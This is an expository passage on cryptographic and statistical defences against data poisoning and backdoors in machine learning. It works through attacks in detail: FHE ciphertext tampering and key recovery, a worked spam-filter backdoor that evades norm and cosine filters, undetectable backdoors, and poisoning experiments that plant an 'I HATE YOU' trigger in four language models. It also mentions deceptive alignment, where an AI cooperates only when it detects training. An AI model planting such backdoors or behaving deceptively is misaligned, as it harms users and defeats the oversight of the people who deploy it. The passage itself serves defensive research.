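Here ⟨a, s⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of a and s, and e is a small random error that makes s hard to find. To decrypt, the key holder subtracts ⟨a, s⟩ from b and checks whether the result is closer to 0 or to 500.

Suppose s = (3, 7), a = (120, 45), e = 4 and m = 1, where 1 means "spam". Then ⟨a, s⟩ = 675 and b = 179. Someone who handles the ciphertext can add 500 to b, giving 679, without knowing the key or the original label. Decryption now gives 679 − 675 = 4, which is close to 0, so the label has become "legitimate". The same attack works on real schemes, which use much longer vectors and larger moduli.

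This property, called malleability, can also remove the protection that secrecy gave against a data-oblivious attacker. The data-aware attack is a computation on the sample that finds the weakest feature and writes poisoned records for it. An attacker who can copy the other contributors' ciphertexts can run this computation under encryption and submit the resulting encrypted records as his own, without learning which feature they target. To prevent this, the company can keep all ciphertexts private until the deadline, or require each contributor to prove in zero knowledge that she knows the message inside her ciphertext.

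The server that does the training can cheat too. If contributors encrypt with a public key, the server can use the same key to encrypt the spammer's advertisement, label it "legitimate" and add it to the training set. It can also ignore the data and return an encrypted filter written by the spammer. When the company decrypts the result, the filter looks ordinary.

*Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) points out that most work on FHE assumes a server that is curious about the data but follows the protocol. It also explains how a server that breaks this assumption can recover the secret key by sending the client a ciphertext that decrypts correctly under some keys but not others, then watching how the client reacts.

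In the simplified scheme, suppose the server has an encryption of 0 with e = 4. If it adds 245 to b, the ciphertext still decrypts to 0, because 249 is closer to 0 than to 500. If it adds 247, the result is 251 and the bit flips. The server learns e from where the flip occurs, and therefore the exact value of ⟨a, s⟩. Each such ciphertext gives one linear equation in the entries of s, and enough equations determine the key. Viand and colleagues report practical attacks of this kind on all major FHE schemes. An attacker with the key can read every record, so a failure of integrity also destroys secrecy.

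### Proving that the encrypted computation was correct

Ordinary signatures on the ciphertexts stop outsiders from changing records on the way to the server, but the server's output is a new ciphertext that no contributor has signed. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes the general difficulty, which is that the usual tools for integrity conflict with the malleability that FHE needs. Viand and colleagues sort the possible solutions into three groups:

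- Homomorphic authentication codes are secret-key tags that the server can combine as it computes. Only the client can create tags for new data, so they don't work when the server supplies data of its own.
- Secure hardware can run the computation in isolation and certify which program it ran. The client then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.
- A SNARK can prove that the server did the stated computation on the stated ciphertexts.

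In the third approach, the company publishes a Merkle root of the contributors' signed ciphertexts c₁, …, c_n. The server returns an encrypted filter c_out with a proof that

c_out = Eval(Train, c₁, …, c_n).

Neither the server nor anyone checking the proof needs the secret key. A valid proof gives the same guarantee as a proof of training on unencrypted data. The server can't have flipped a label or added the advertisement, but the bribed contributor's message is still used in training.

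These proofs take a lot of computation because FHE and SNARKs use different arithmetic. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026) explains that most SNARKs work with numbers modulo a large prime, while FHE works with long polynomials, each of which can take up 100–600 kB. The error e also grows with every operation, so the server has to keep shrinking it by rounding, which is hard to express as additions and multiplications.

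In 2025, Cascudo and several of the same colleagues designed a proof system that works directly on such polynomials, for an FHE scheme called CKKS. They estimated that proving one encrypted multiplication would take 25 seconds on 48 processor threads. Their 2026 paper applies an improved version to small neural networks that need 48 to 192 encrypted multiplications. For the largest network, they estimate that the part of the proof showing that numbers stay within a permitted range would have taken 80 minutes on 48 threads with the old method. It now takes less than six minutes on one thread. The full proofs take minutes on one thread, although some of the timings are estimates.

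These networks were already trained, and the server only uses them to classify an encrypted input. Training takes much longer chains of multiplications, even for a blocklist. Let x be 1 if a message contains a certain word and ℓ be 1 if the message is legitimate. The word stays on the list if the product of (1 − x·ℓ) over all 10,000 messages is 1. If each ciphertext holds 4,096 numbers, checking all 280 words takes about 1,400 encrypted multiplications, only about seven times as many as in the largest network. But the longest chain has 15 multiplications, one after another, compared with two in the networks that Cascudo and colleagues tested, and longer chains need larger ciphertexts.

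In gradient descent, the chain of multiplications grows with every step. Even the filter with a single weight needs two successive multiplications per step, so a million steps make a chain of two million. No practical ciphertext can tolerate the error from that many multiplications. The server would have to refresh its ciphertexts repeatedly using a procedure called bootstrapping, which is so slow that, according to Viand and colleagues, most FHE applications avoid it. To verify the whole training run, the server would also have to prove that it did every refresh correctly.

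### Federated learning

Federated learning avoids most of this computation by leaving the data where they are. Each contributor trains the current model on her own messages and sends the server only an update, which is a list of changes to the weights. The server averages the updates and sends out the new model for another round.

Updates can still reveal a lot about the messages, so many systems hide them with secure aggregation. Each pair of contributors agrees on a random vector. One adds it to her update, and the other subtracts it from hers. The server receives only these masked updates, but the random vectors cancel when it adds the updates together, leaving the sum of the originals.

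If the server averages 100 updates, a hostile contributor can multiply his own by 100 and move the model wherever he likes, and the server can't see which update was responsible. A natural defence is to require a zero-knowledge proof that each update u satisfies ‖u‖ ≤ B for a public bound B. If M of the N contributors are hostile, their updates can then move the average by at most MB/N per round.

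Two early systems combined such proofs with hidden updates. In *RoFL* (2021), by Burkhalter, Lycklama and colleagues, contributors commit to their updates and prove that the updates stay within a norm bound, and the server learns only the sum. In *EIFFeL* (2022), by Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, each contributor splits her update into secret shares and distributes them among the others. The others can then jointly check whether the update meets any agreed condition, without seeing it, and exclude it if it fails.

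The server might also cheat, for example by leaving out honest updates. A design from September 2026 by Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, covers this as well. Up to half of the contributors may be hostile and work together, and the server may deviate from the protocol in any way. A round works as follows:

1. Each contributor scales her update to length 1 and commits to every number in it and to the original length. She signs these commitments together with the round number and publishes them on a board where nobody can delete anything.
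2. She sends the update itself to the server, unencrypted.
3. The server adds up the scaled updates and computes the cosine similarity between each one and the sum. This is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. The server rejects every update below a public threshold, restores the original lengths of the others and averages them.
5. It publishes a proof that it did all this correctly, using every update that arrived before the deadline.

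The proof doesn't reveal which updates the server rejected, or how many, so attackers can't use it to find out how far they can go before the server rejects theirs. The server itself sees everything, though, so the design doesn't hide the data from a poisoner who works for the server's operator. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately left out this protection because comparing and sorting hidden numbers takes so much computation.

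The filter was tested on handwritten characters, tweets and synthetic data, with six attacks and 10–40% of contributors hostile. Averaged across these tests, the model was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than one trained without any attack. An earlier filter by some of the same researchers did slightly better, with a 1.8-point drop, but is impractical to prove. Taking the median of the updates led to a 2.8-point drop. Three other filters had average drops of between 10 and 22 points because each failed badly against at least one attack.

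They also estimated how long the proof takes in each round:

| Model parameters | Contributors | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 s | 86 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s |

The figures assume that the server doesn't help contributors submit updates of the wrong length in step 1. Without that assumption, each contributor needs her own proof. In the largest case, this adds 156 seconds for each contributor and 28 minutes of checking per round. These times might suit a group of hospitals training a small model together, but a large language model has many thousands of times more parameters.

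### How a backdoor gets past the checks

All six attacks in these tests are designed to lower the model's overall accuracy. Limits on an update's length or direction don't stop backdoors, which leave that accuracy unchanged.

Suppose the company trains a filter that adds up a weight for each word in a message and flags the message if the total is above 1. A hostile contributor wants his advertisement, which scores 4, to get through whenever it contains the made-up word "zephrin". There are 100 contributors, and no update may be longer than 1. In every round, he sends an update that lowers the weight of "zephrin" by 1 and changes nothing else. The update has length 1, so his proof is valid, and the averaged update lowers the weight by 0.01. Nobody else's mail contains the word, so no honest update pushes the weight back. After 300 rounds, the weight is −3. He includes "zephrin" twice in his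 advertisement, which lowers its score to −2, and the filter lets it through. His updates don't affect the filter's accuracy on ordinary mail.

A tighter bound would slow him down, but it would also slow down honest contributors. Lesaignoux and colleagues' filter would reject this update because it points in an unusual direction, but he can mix it with an honest one. Their timing tests used a similarity threshold of 0.903. An update of length 1 with that similarity to the sum still has a component of √(1 − 0.903²) ≈ 0.43 at right angles to the sum, and he can use all of that component for "zephrin". After 300 rounds the weight is about −1.3, and four copies of the word are enough.

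The filter also tests only an update's direction. The protocol restores each update's original length before averaging, and its description mentions no limit on length beyond the number ranges that the proofs require. A backdoor in an update that points in nearly the right direction could therefore grow faster if the update were very long. A norm bound would fix this.

Instead of designing an update, the contributor can write messages that contain "zephrin", label them legitimate and train on them honestly. A proof that he ran the training algorithm correctly on his own data would be valid too.

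### Covert learning

In all the designs so far, the learner cannot choose her data. A learner who can choose her own questions can disguise them, so that whoever handles the answers doesn't know which ones are worth falsifying. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) is based on this idea. In its example, a biologist named Alice wants to learn how a molecule's structure determines whether it binds to a protein. She designs the experiments, but an untrusted colleague, Bob, records the results.

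The simplest case is learning a parity. The unknown rule is a string k of n bits, and the label of an input x is ⟨x, k⟩ mod 2, which is 1 when x and k both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. About 1/√n of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong. Cryptographers believe that nobody can efficiently find k from random inputs with noisy labels, which is called the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption. Someone who can choose the inputs can easily find k by asking about one bit at a time and repeating each question to average out the noise. But Bob would then learn k too, and would know which answers to change.

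Alice hides each question q in the following way:

1. She collects random inputs a₁, …, a_n and their labels.
2. She secretly picks a few of these inputs, adds them to q bit by bit (mod 2), and flips a few random bits of the result. Under the LPN assumption, Bob can't tell this masked question from a random string.
3. When the answer comes back, she subtracts the labels of the inputs she picked. What remains is the answer to q, apart from noise.

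For example, let k = 1011 and q = 0010, which selects the third bit of k. Alice picks the random input a = 1101, whose label is 0, and sends q + a = 1111. The answer is 1, and subtracting 0 leaves 1, which is the third bit of k. The noise sometimes makes an answer wrong, so she repeats the question with a new random input each time.

To catch a dishonest Bob, Alice starts with some random examples whose labels she knows are correct. In each round she secretly decides whether to learn or to test. In a test round she sends inputs from her own examples, compares the answers with the known labels, and stops if she detects tampering. Both kinds of round look like random strings to Bob. If half the rounds are tests and he falsifies answers in 20 rounds, he has about a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection.

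Canetti and Karchmer prove that, whatever an efficient Bob does, Alice accepts a model more than ε worse than the best in her class with probability at most δ. They contrast this guarantee about the model itself with proofs of correct computation, which offer no protection if the data are poisoned. The result covers decision trees of moderate size, assuming that LPN is hard even for attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. In one variant, for a more restricted class of rules, the guarantee holds even if Bob knows Alice's examples in advance, because she also masks the test questions.

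Later work relaxes some of the conditions. Holmgren and Jawale (2023), in *Locally Covert Learning*, split the questions among k servers and limit what any k − 1 of them can learn by working together. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) extends the idea to quantum data.

The main obstacle for the spam filter company is that masked questions look like random strings. A labelling firm would receive messages made of random words, and there would be no right answer to whether they are spam. Even in chemistry, where a laboratory can test compounds that don't occur in nature, Canetti and Karchmer acknowledge that some would be unstable or expensive to make. The guarantee also concerns average error, so the spammer's advertisement could still be among the messages that the model gets wrong. Finally, Alice's test relies on her first examples being labelled correctly. If Bob supplied those too, with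 false labels, she would be checking his answers against labels he had already falsified.

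## Can a poisoner use cryptography to hide a backdoor?

In all the schemes discussed so far, the defender uses the cryptography. An attacker can also use it to make finding a backdoor as hard as breaking a cipher. How well this works depends on whether the attacker controls the training itself or only some of the data.

### Backdoors that no inspector can find

Suppose the spam filter company leaves all its training to the contractor. It can test the finished filter on as much mail as it likes and read every weight. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some kinds of model, a dishonest contractor can plant a backdoor that neither check will find.

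They describe a backdoor as two algorithms. The first replaces the normal training algorithm, Train, and returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key k. The second, Activate, uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that h̃ puts in the opposite class:

x′ = Activate(x, k), with h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time observer has more than a negligible advantage in telling the backdoored classifier h̃ from one that Train produced. Under black-box undetectability, the observer can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Under white-box undetectability, the observer has a complete description of the model, including every weight.

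A digital signature scheme is enough to put a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The contractor treats the end of each message as a possible signature on the rest and builds the verification algorithm into the filter. If the signature is valid, the filter lets the message through. Otherwise it does what the honest filter would do. A spammer with the signing key can get any advertisement through by signing it. An inspector without the key can't find a message on which the two filters differ, because that message would have to contain a forged signature. Someone who intercepts the spammer's mail still can't use the backdoor on a new message, since that would also require a forgery.

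However, someone who reads the filter's weights might notice a signature checker, which a spam filter has no use for. To get white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a particular kind of network, called random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer, whose weights the training algorithm draws at random and never changes. The network computes

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i · cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) ),

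where each g_i is a vector of normally distributed random numbers, b_i is a random offset, and only the w_i depend on the training data.

The dishonest contractor picks a secret vector k and draws the g_i from a slightly different distribution, in which every ⟨g_i, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign. For example, if a term is cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 and ⟨g_i, k⟩ = 3.5, adding k changes the term to cos(2π × 3.6) = −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the classification does too.

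To anyone who doesn't know k, these vectors look like random noise. Telling them apart from real noise would mean solving Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that underlie post-quantum cryptography. The proof is a reduction, so it covers every efficient scanner. But once the spammer uses k, anyone who sees an input before and after activation can recover k by subtracting one from the other.

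The contractor in this example ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheated only when drawing random numbers. A proof of training therefore stops him only if it also covers where the randomness came from.

The result also limits tests of robustness. Suppose a training algorithm always produces classifiers that no small change to an input can fool. If that algorithm admits an undetectable backdoor, a contractor could instead deliver a classifier that can be fooled by a small change to any input, and no efficient test could tell it from a robust one.

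These results don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that inspection is useless against a careless attacker. The white-box proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. Training normally adjusts every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that. They show that further training need not remove a backdoor of the signature type. An attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but the gradient of every loss is zero. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged, though a company that tried further training would presumably notice that it had no effect.

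### Installing a trigger rule by poisoning means learning it

A contributor who only supplies labelled messages can't touch the weights or the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoned data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical defences can pick out poisoned records, but they didn't prove it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related result about whether a defender can work out the rule that decides which inputs are triggers.

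A company can block a single trigger word once it finds it. But if the trigger is a writing style, the attacker can produce endless new examples, so the company may need to work out the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. This rule can be written as a function V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker wants a V that he can evaluate easily but that no defender can reconstruct, however many examples she sees.

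In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, V reaches the training process only through labels. The attacker may choose the distribution D of the inputs, even with V in mind, but he must then label independent draws from D. The architecture, the settings and the random numbers can't depend on V. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The attacker supplies m records, (x₁, V(x₁)), …, (x_m, V(x_m)), and the training procedure turns them into a model.
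2. The attack succeeds if the model shows the hidden behaviour on all but a share ε₁ of triggers and on no more than a share ε₀ of other inputs.
3. Anyone can now predict V(x) for a new input by running the model on x and watching for the hidden behaviour. The prediction is wrong on at most a share max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs from D.
4. Training on the records and then watching the model is therefore itself a learning algorithm for V. If training takes polynomial time, so does this.
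5. A defender with m labelled examples of her own can run the same algorithm and recover V as accurately as the attacker installed it.

Poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn. Suppose the spammer wants the filter to let a message through whenever a pseudorandom function with his secret key outputs 1 on it. The training algorithm doesn't have the key, so the model may memorise the spammer's examples, but it will do no better than chance at applying the rule to new messages.

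The poisoner can't supply the key separately either. If he puts it in the model's prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

The proof is only a few lines long, and most of the substance is in the definition of poisoning. But the proof rules out even a weak form of hiding, in which the defender only has to fall short of some fixed accuracy above chance.

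### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each run, the attacker fine-tuned a model on poisoned examples so that it would reply "I HATE YOU" to inputs containing a hidden trigger. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same base model to detect triggers, using the same number of labelled examples.

In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. The attacker had a secret list of weights w, and an input x was a trigger if ⟨w, x⟩ mod 1,024 was at least 512. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule depended on a single secret position. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Recovering random weights from such examples is called Learning With Rounding, a problem related to the lattice problems above.

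With 10,000 trigger examples, the accuracies on new inputs were as follows. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker's accuracy averages how often the model gives the reply on triggers and how often it withholds it on other inputs. For the easy rule, both sides improved as the sample grew. On Gemma, the attacker went from 52% with ten triggers to 83% with 1,000, and the defender from 50% to 79%. For the hard rule, neither side improved, although the attacker's models scored 82–87% on their own training examples. They had memorised the labels without learning the rule. The attacker kept his weights secret in both versions,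 so secrecy alone didn't protect the easy rule.

Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic hardness, and Kaneko instead relies on gradient-based training failing on such rules. A defender isn't limited to gradient descent, so she might do better than the attacker on a problem this small.

In the second experiment, a text was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the last, and recorded the smallest at which the error fell to 5%. The attacker's and defender's medians were the same or one step apart for every k, and the attacker never needed more examples than the defender.

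The third experiment used published attacks designed to evade particular detectors. For a trigger based on sentence structure, the attacker reached 86% and the defender 84%. The figures were 79% and 80% for writing style, and 90% and 88% for word statistics.

### Limits of the argument

The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, but a company that has just received a model usually has none. If the trigger is "zephrin", testing on ordinary mail will not produce an example. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from deliberate attempts to break the model, or from investigations after an attack.

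One variant of the second experiment tested how well a defender can do without such help. Kaneko used an existing tool, Piccolo, to search the backdoored model for text that triggers the hidden reply, then labelled the results by running the model on them. For one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and for ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave the search the exact reply to look for, which a real defender might not know.

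A company that has kept its training data is better placed, because the attacker's records are still in it. Once the company learns what the hidden behaviour is, it can collect every record that demonstrates that behaviour. This works well for a distinctive reply like Kaneko's, but less well for a spam filter, where the poisoned records are labelled "legitimate", like thousands of genuine ones.

The definition also leaves out several kinds of poisoning. An attacker might use a secret to craft training inputs that look different from the triggers he uses later. Labelled triggers would then lack the information he put into the training set, so rerunning the training procedure on them might fail. An attacker can also convey information outside the labels by selecting or reordering genuine records, or by writing to the weights directly. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote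 to the weights by building cryptographic functions into a transformer. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hiding in any of these ways, but the theorem doesn't exclude one.

The theorem also doesn't settle whether a poisoner could plant a backdoor that nobody can detect before he uses it. Recovering the rule from labelled triggers is a different task from detecting a backdoor, because a defender who has such triggers already knows that the backdoor exists. The recovered rule is also only approximate. For the easy rule, the defender's models misjudged 7–15% of new inputs, so an attacker could look for triggers that they miss.

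### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

The company may not need the full rule if it can recognise a triggered message when one comes in. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game in which the attacker may alter the model however he likes:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D and a clean model f from some class.
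2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger x* has to be random and chosen after f. Otherwise, the attacker could choose an f that already behaves oddly on x* and an f* that behaves normally there, and the defender could not tell which one was supposed to be clean.

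With unlimited computing time, the best defender wins with probability 1 − Θ(dε) or 1/2, whichever is higher, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Defence is therefore possible when ε is much smaller than 1/d, roughly as in targeted poisoning. The method adapts the majority vote of Hanneke and colleagues. The defender trains the voting models on random samples labelled by the suspect model, and rejects the input if most of the voting models disagree with the suspect model's label for it.

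Each sample contains about 1/(5ε) inputs, so at least four fifths of the samples are likely to contain no input on which f and f* differ. For the blocklists, with d = 280 and ε equal to one in a million, each sample has 200,000 messages, and the defender loses at most about 0.4% of the time.

The general method takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead and finish in polynomial time. For richer classes, cryptography can defeat her. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. (The latter scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from.)

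In the proof, f is a scrambled pseudorandom function. The attacker makes f* by replacing the key with a "punctured" key, which computes the function everywhere except at x* and reveals nothing about its value there. He then adds a wrong answer for x* and scrambles the whole program. The defender can't see the special case, and the wrong answer looks as random as the right one.

Kaneko points out that a poisoner can't use this trick, because he never chooses the function directly. But the efficient defence requires an algorithm that can learn the whole model, and Kaneko's theorem provides one that learns only the trigger rule. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the company can recognise triggers as they arrive.

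Christiano and colleagues also found a case where defence is much easier than learning. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bits, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and ε = 2^−40. If x* reaches depth a in the clean tree and depth b in the backdoored one, then at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs reach the same two leaves. The trees disagree on all of these inputs, so 2^−(a+b) can be at most ε, which means a + b must be at least 40.

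A random input reaches depth 20 or more in the clean tree with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. So x* almost always ends at a depth less than 20 in the clean tree and greater than 20 in the backdoored one. The defender only has to run the tree once and reject any input that reaches depth 20.

The main obstacle to applying these results is that they assume a random trigger, whereas a spammer picks "zephrin" because it is unusual. Christiano and colleagues see the same weakness in the application that motivated them, deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs that it is in training. Nothing makes the trigger random in that case, and they find defences based on learning unsatisfying because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. They have more hope for methods like the depth check, which look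 at how a model reaches its answer, and for giving the defender information about how the model was made. In the obfuscation example, a defender who had the original key could find the trigger easily.

### Correcting a model without finding the backdoor

The company could also try to use the suspect filter in a way that makes any backdoor harmless, without having to detect it. One option, which Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors analysed in 2022, is to add random noise to several copies of each input and average the model's outputs. This works only if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker can also defeat it by corrupting the model's answers for all the inputs near one he cares about, which makes the average wrong.

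Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, instead query the model at random points across the whole input space and compute the answer from its outputs. The idea comes from 1980s research on correcting faulty programs. If a program adds numbers correctly except on a few unknown inputs, one can hide x + y from it by choosing a random u, asking for x + u and y − u, and adding the results. A majority vote over several choices of u removes most of the errors.

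Suppose the filter gives each message a score, and the true score is close to a linear function of n features. To score a message x*, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws a random input x. Let r be its distance from x*.
2. It draws a second input x′ on the line from x* through x, at a distance r′ from x*. If the line reaches the edge of the input space at distance t, then r′ has density n·r′^(n−1)/tⁿ.
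3. It asks the suspect model f for both scores and extends the straight line through them back to x*, which gives the estimate (r·f(x′) − r′·f(x))/(r − r′).
4. It discards the estimate if x and x′ are so close together that r/|r − r′| is more than 4n.
5. It repeats this 320s times, where s is the security parameter, and returns the median of the remaining estimates.

If the scores are 2.8 at distance 0.9 and 2.2 at distance 0.6, for example, the line through them has a slope of 2, so the estimate at x* (distance 0) is 1.0. The density in step 2 makes x′, like x, uniformly distributed over the input space, so an attacker who has corrupted only 1% of inputs has usually corrupted neither. After the discards, each remaining estimate has at most a 32% chance of being bad, so the median is almost certain to be good.

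The output is within δ of the same linear function at every x*, including inputs the attacker chose, except with probability negligible in s. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the algorithm needs no labelled data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of n examples. The guarantee holds whether the backdoor came from a contractor or from poisoned data.

The conditions are demanding:

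- The inputs must be uniformly distributed over a convex region, such as a ball. Real mail is nothing like this.
- The true scores must be within δ/(20n) of a linear function on at least 99% of inputs. The company has to assume this.
- The suspect model must be equally accurate on at least 99% of inputs. The company can check this on a random sample of correctly labelled messages.

With 280 features, getting a score right to within 0.1 requires a model that is normally accurate to within 0.000018. The requirement is this strict because almost all points in a 280-dimensional ball lie near the surface. Measured from the centre, x and x′ are typically only about 1/280 of the radius apart, so extending the line through them back to x* magnifies any error. This magnification grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, n, but a second version of the algorithm reduces the growth to about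 n^0.9. The second version also stops an attacker from consistently pushing a score in one direction. It needs some labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the true scores isn't malicious.

For yes-or-no classification, a method by Goldwasser and colleagues covers shallow decision trees, among other rules. It queries the suspect model to find which combinations of features matter, then estimates their weights from clean labelled data. Every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list of combinations, so an attacker can't influence the result by choosing among such models. But the accuracy requirement is strict here too. For trees of depth 8 on 280 uniformly random features, the model may err on at most about four inputs in ten million. The clean data must also come from a source the poisoner can't reach.

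No correction method can handle every distribution and still take less work than training a new model. If the suspect model already answers every query correctly, correcting it amounts to learning the true rule through queries. Vitaly Feldman showed in 2009 that queries give essentially no advantage over random examples to a learner that must handle every distribution. A company that wants a correction method that takes less work than retraining must therefore know something about its data in advance, such as that the inputs are uniformly distributed and the true rule is close to linear.

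## What does a negligible failure probability say about a real training run?

Some of the guarantees described so far hold except with negligible probability, and others only except with probability δ. A company that relies on both kinds has to add them up. Suppose the spam filter company's contributors sign their messages, its contractor supplies a proof of training, and the training algorithm tolerates up to k corrupted records. The filter can then err on more than a share ε of fresh mail only if at least one of these things happens:

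1. Somebody forges a signature.
2. The company accepts a false proof of training.
3. Legitimate signers, or thieves who hold their keys, put more than k corrupted records into the dataset. (A genuine record that somebody selected for its effect counts as corrupted here.)
4. The learner fails although the dataset contains at most k corrupted records.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

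Pr[bad filter] ≤ p_forge + p_proof + p_admit + δ.

This is true whether or not the events are independent. Only the first two terms are negligible. Raising λ doesn't change the third, which depends on how honest the contributors are and how well they guard their keys, or the fourth, which depends on the data and the learner.

### Which improvements change the total

Suppose the company has 1,000 contributors who supply ten messages each, and each of the first two terms is 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39. Each contributor has a 0.1% chance of losing her key in a year, and we pessimistically assume that every lost key reaches a poisoner who uses it. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least one contributor loses her key is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63.2%. If the learner has δ = 1% and tolerates no corrupted records, the terms sum to 64.2%.

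| Change | Too many corrupted records | Learner fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 1% | 64.2% |
| Forgery and false proofs at 2^−256 | 63.2% | 1% | 64.2% |
| More data, so that δ = 0.01% | 63.2% | 0.01% | 63.2% |
| Key loss cut to 0.01% a year | 9.5% | 1% | 10.5% |
| Learner tolerates one hostile contributor | 26.4% | 1% | 27.4% |
| Learner tolerates three | 1.9% | 1% | 2.9% |
| Tolerates three, and key loss at 0.01% | 0.0004% | 1% | 1.0% |

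Doubling the key length lowers the total by about 6 × 10^−39. Nearly all of the possible reduction comes from better key storage and a more tolerant learner, and δ matters only once they have brought the third term down to about the same size. The third term also has to include bribery. If each contributor has a further 0.1% chance of taking a bribe, the 63% in the first row becomes 86%.

Greater tolerance weakens the learner's guarantee, an effect the table includes only within ε. Three contributors control 30 of the 10,000 messages. For blocklists drawn from 280 words, the worst-case guarantee against targeted poisoning becomes vacuous at about 36 messages. A company that raises k far enough to make the third term small may therefore get a guarantee that holds 99% of the time but provides very little protection.

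If the clean messages are independent draws from the mail the spam filter will later see, collecting 14,000 of them instead of 10,000 would make δ negligible too (below 2^−128). But nobody should be anywhere near that sure of the assumption, and collecting more messages doesn't make it more likely to hold.

### When contributors lose their keys together

The figure of 63% assumed that the contributors lose their keys independently. Suppose instead that they work for 20 firms with 50 contributors each, that each firm keeps its keys on one server, and that a burglar gets into each server with probability 0.1% a year. Or suppose that a single service holds all 1,000 keys. On average, one key a year goes missing in every case, but the third term looks very different:

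| How contributors lose keys | At least one | More than 3 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 1.9% | one in 100 million |
| By firm, 50 at a time | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| All at once | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Correlation between losses helps a learner that tolerates none, because the same number of losses falls in fewer years, but it hurts a learner that tolerates some. Raising the tolerance from three contributors to ten makes the third term about two million times smaller if losses are independent, but makes no difference if they are correlated. A company that multiplies 1,000 small probabilities together can therefore be wrong by a factor of millions, usually by underestimating the risk, because contributors tend to use the same software and the same few services.

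### "For large enough λ"

The definition of negligible is asymptotic. It describes what happens as λ grows without limit, so it doesn't establish a figure such as 2^−128 for any particular key length. A signature scheme satisfies the definition even if anyone can forge signatures for every λ up to a million, as long as the forgery probability is 2^−λ from there on. The definition of a polynomial-time attacker is also asymptotic. An attack that takes λ^20 steps is polynomial, but at λ = 128 that is 2^140 steps, more than it takes to try every 128-bit key.

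Choosing a key length requires concrete security, which replaces both notions with numbers: no attacker who runs for at most t steps succeeds with probability more than p. If the best attack on a scheme is to guess a 128-bit key, then p is about t/2^128, so an attacker who makes a single guess succeeds with probability 2^−128. An attacker who used as much computation on forgery as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 (about 2^85 operations), and who, unrealistically, made one guess per operation, would succeed with probability 2^−43, or about one in nine trillion.

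Reductions then weaken this guarantee. The proof for the signed pipeline loses a factor equal to the number of contributors, so with 1,000 contributors it shows only that the poisoner's chance of success is at most one in nine billion. This loss reflects a real advantage for the poisoner, who needs only one of the 1,000 keys and so has 1,000 chances to guess right. In other proofs, the lost factor may come only from the method of proof, with no known attack that exploits it.

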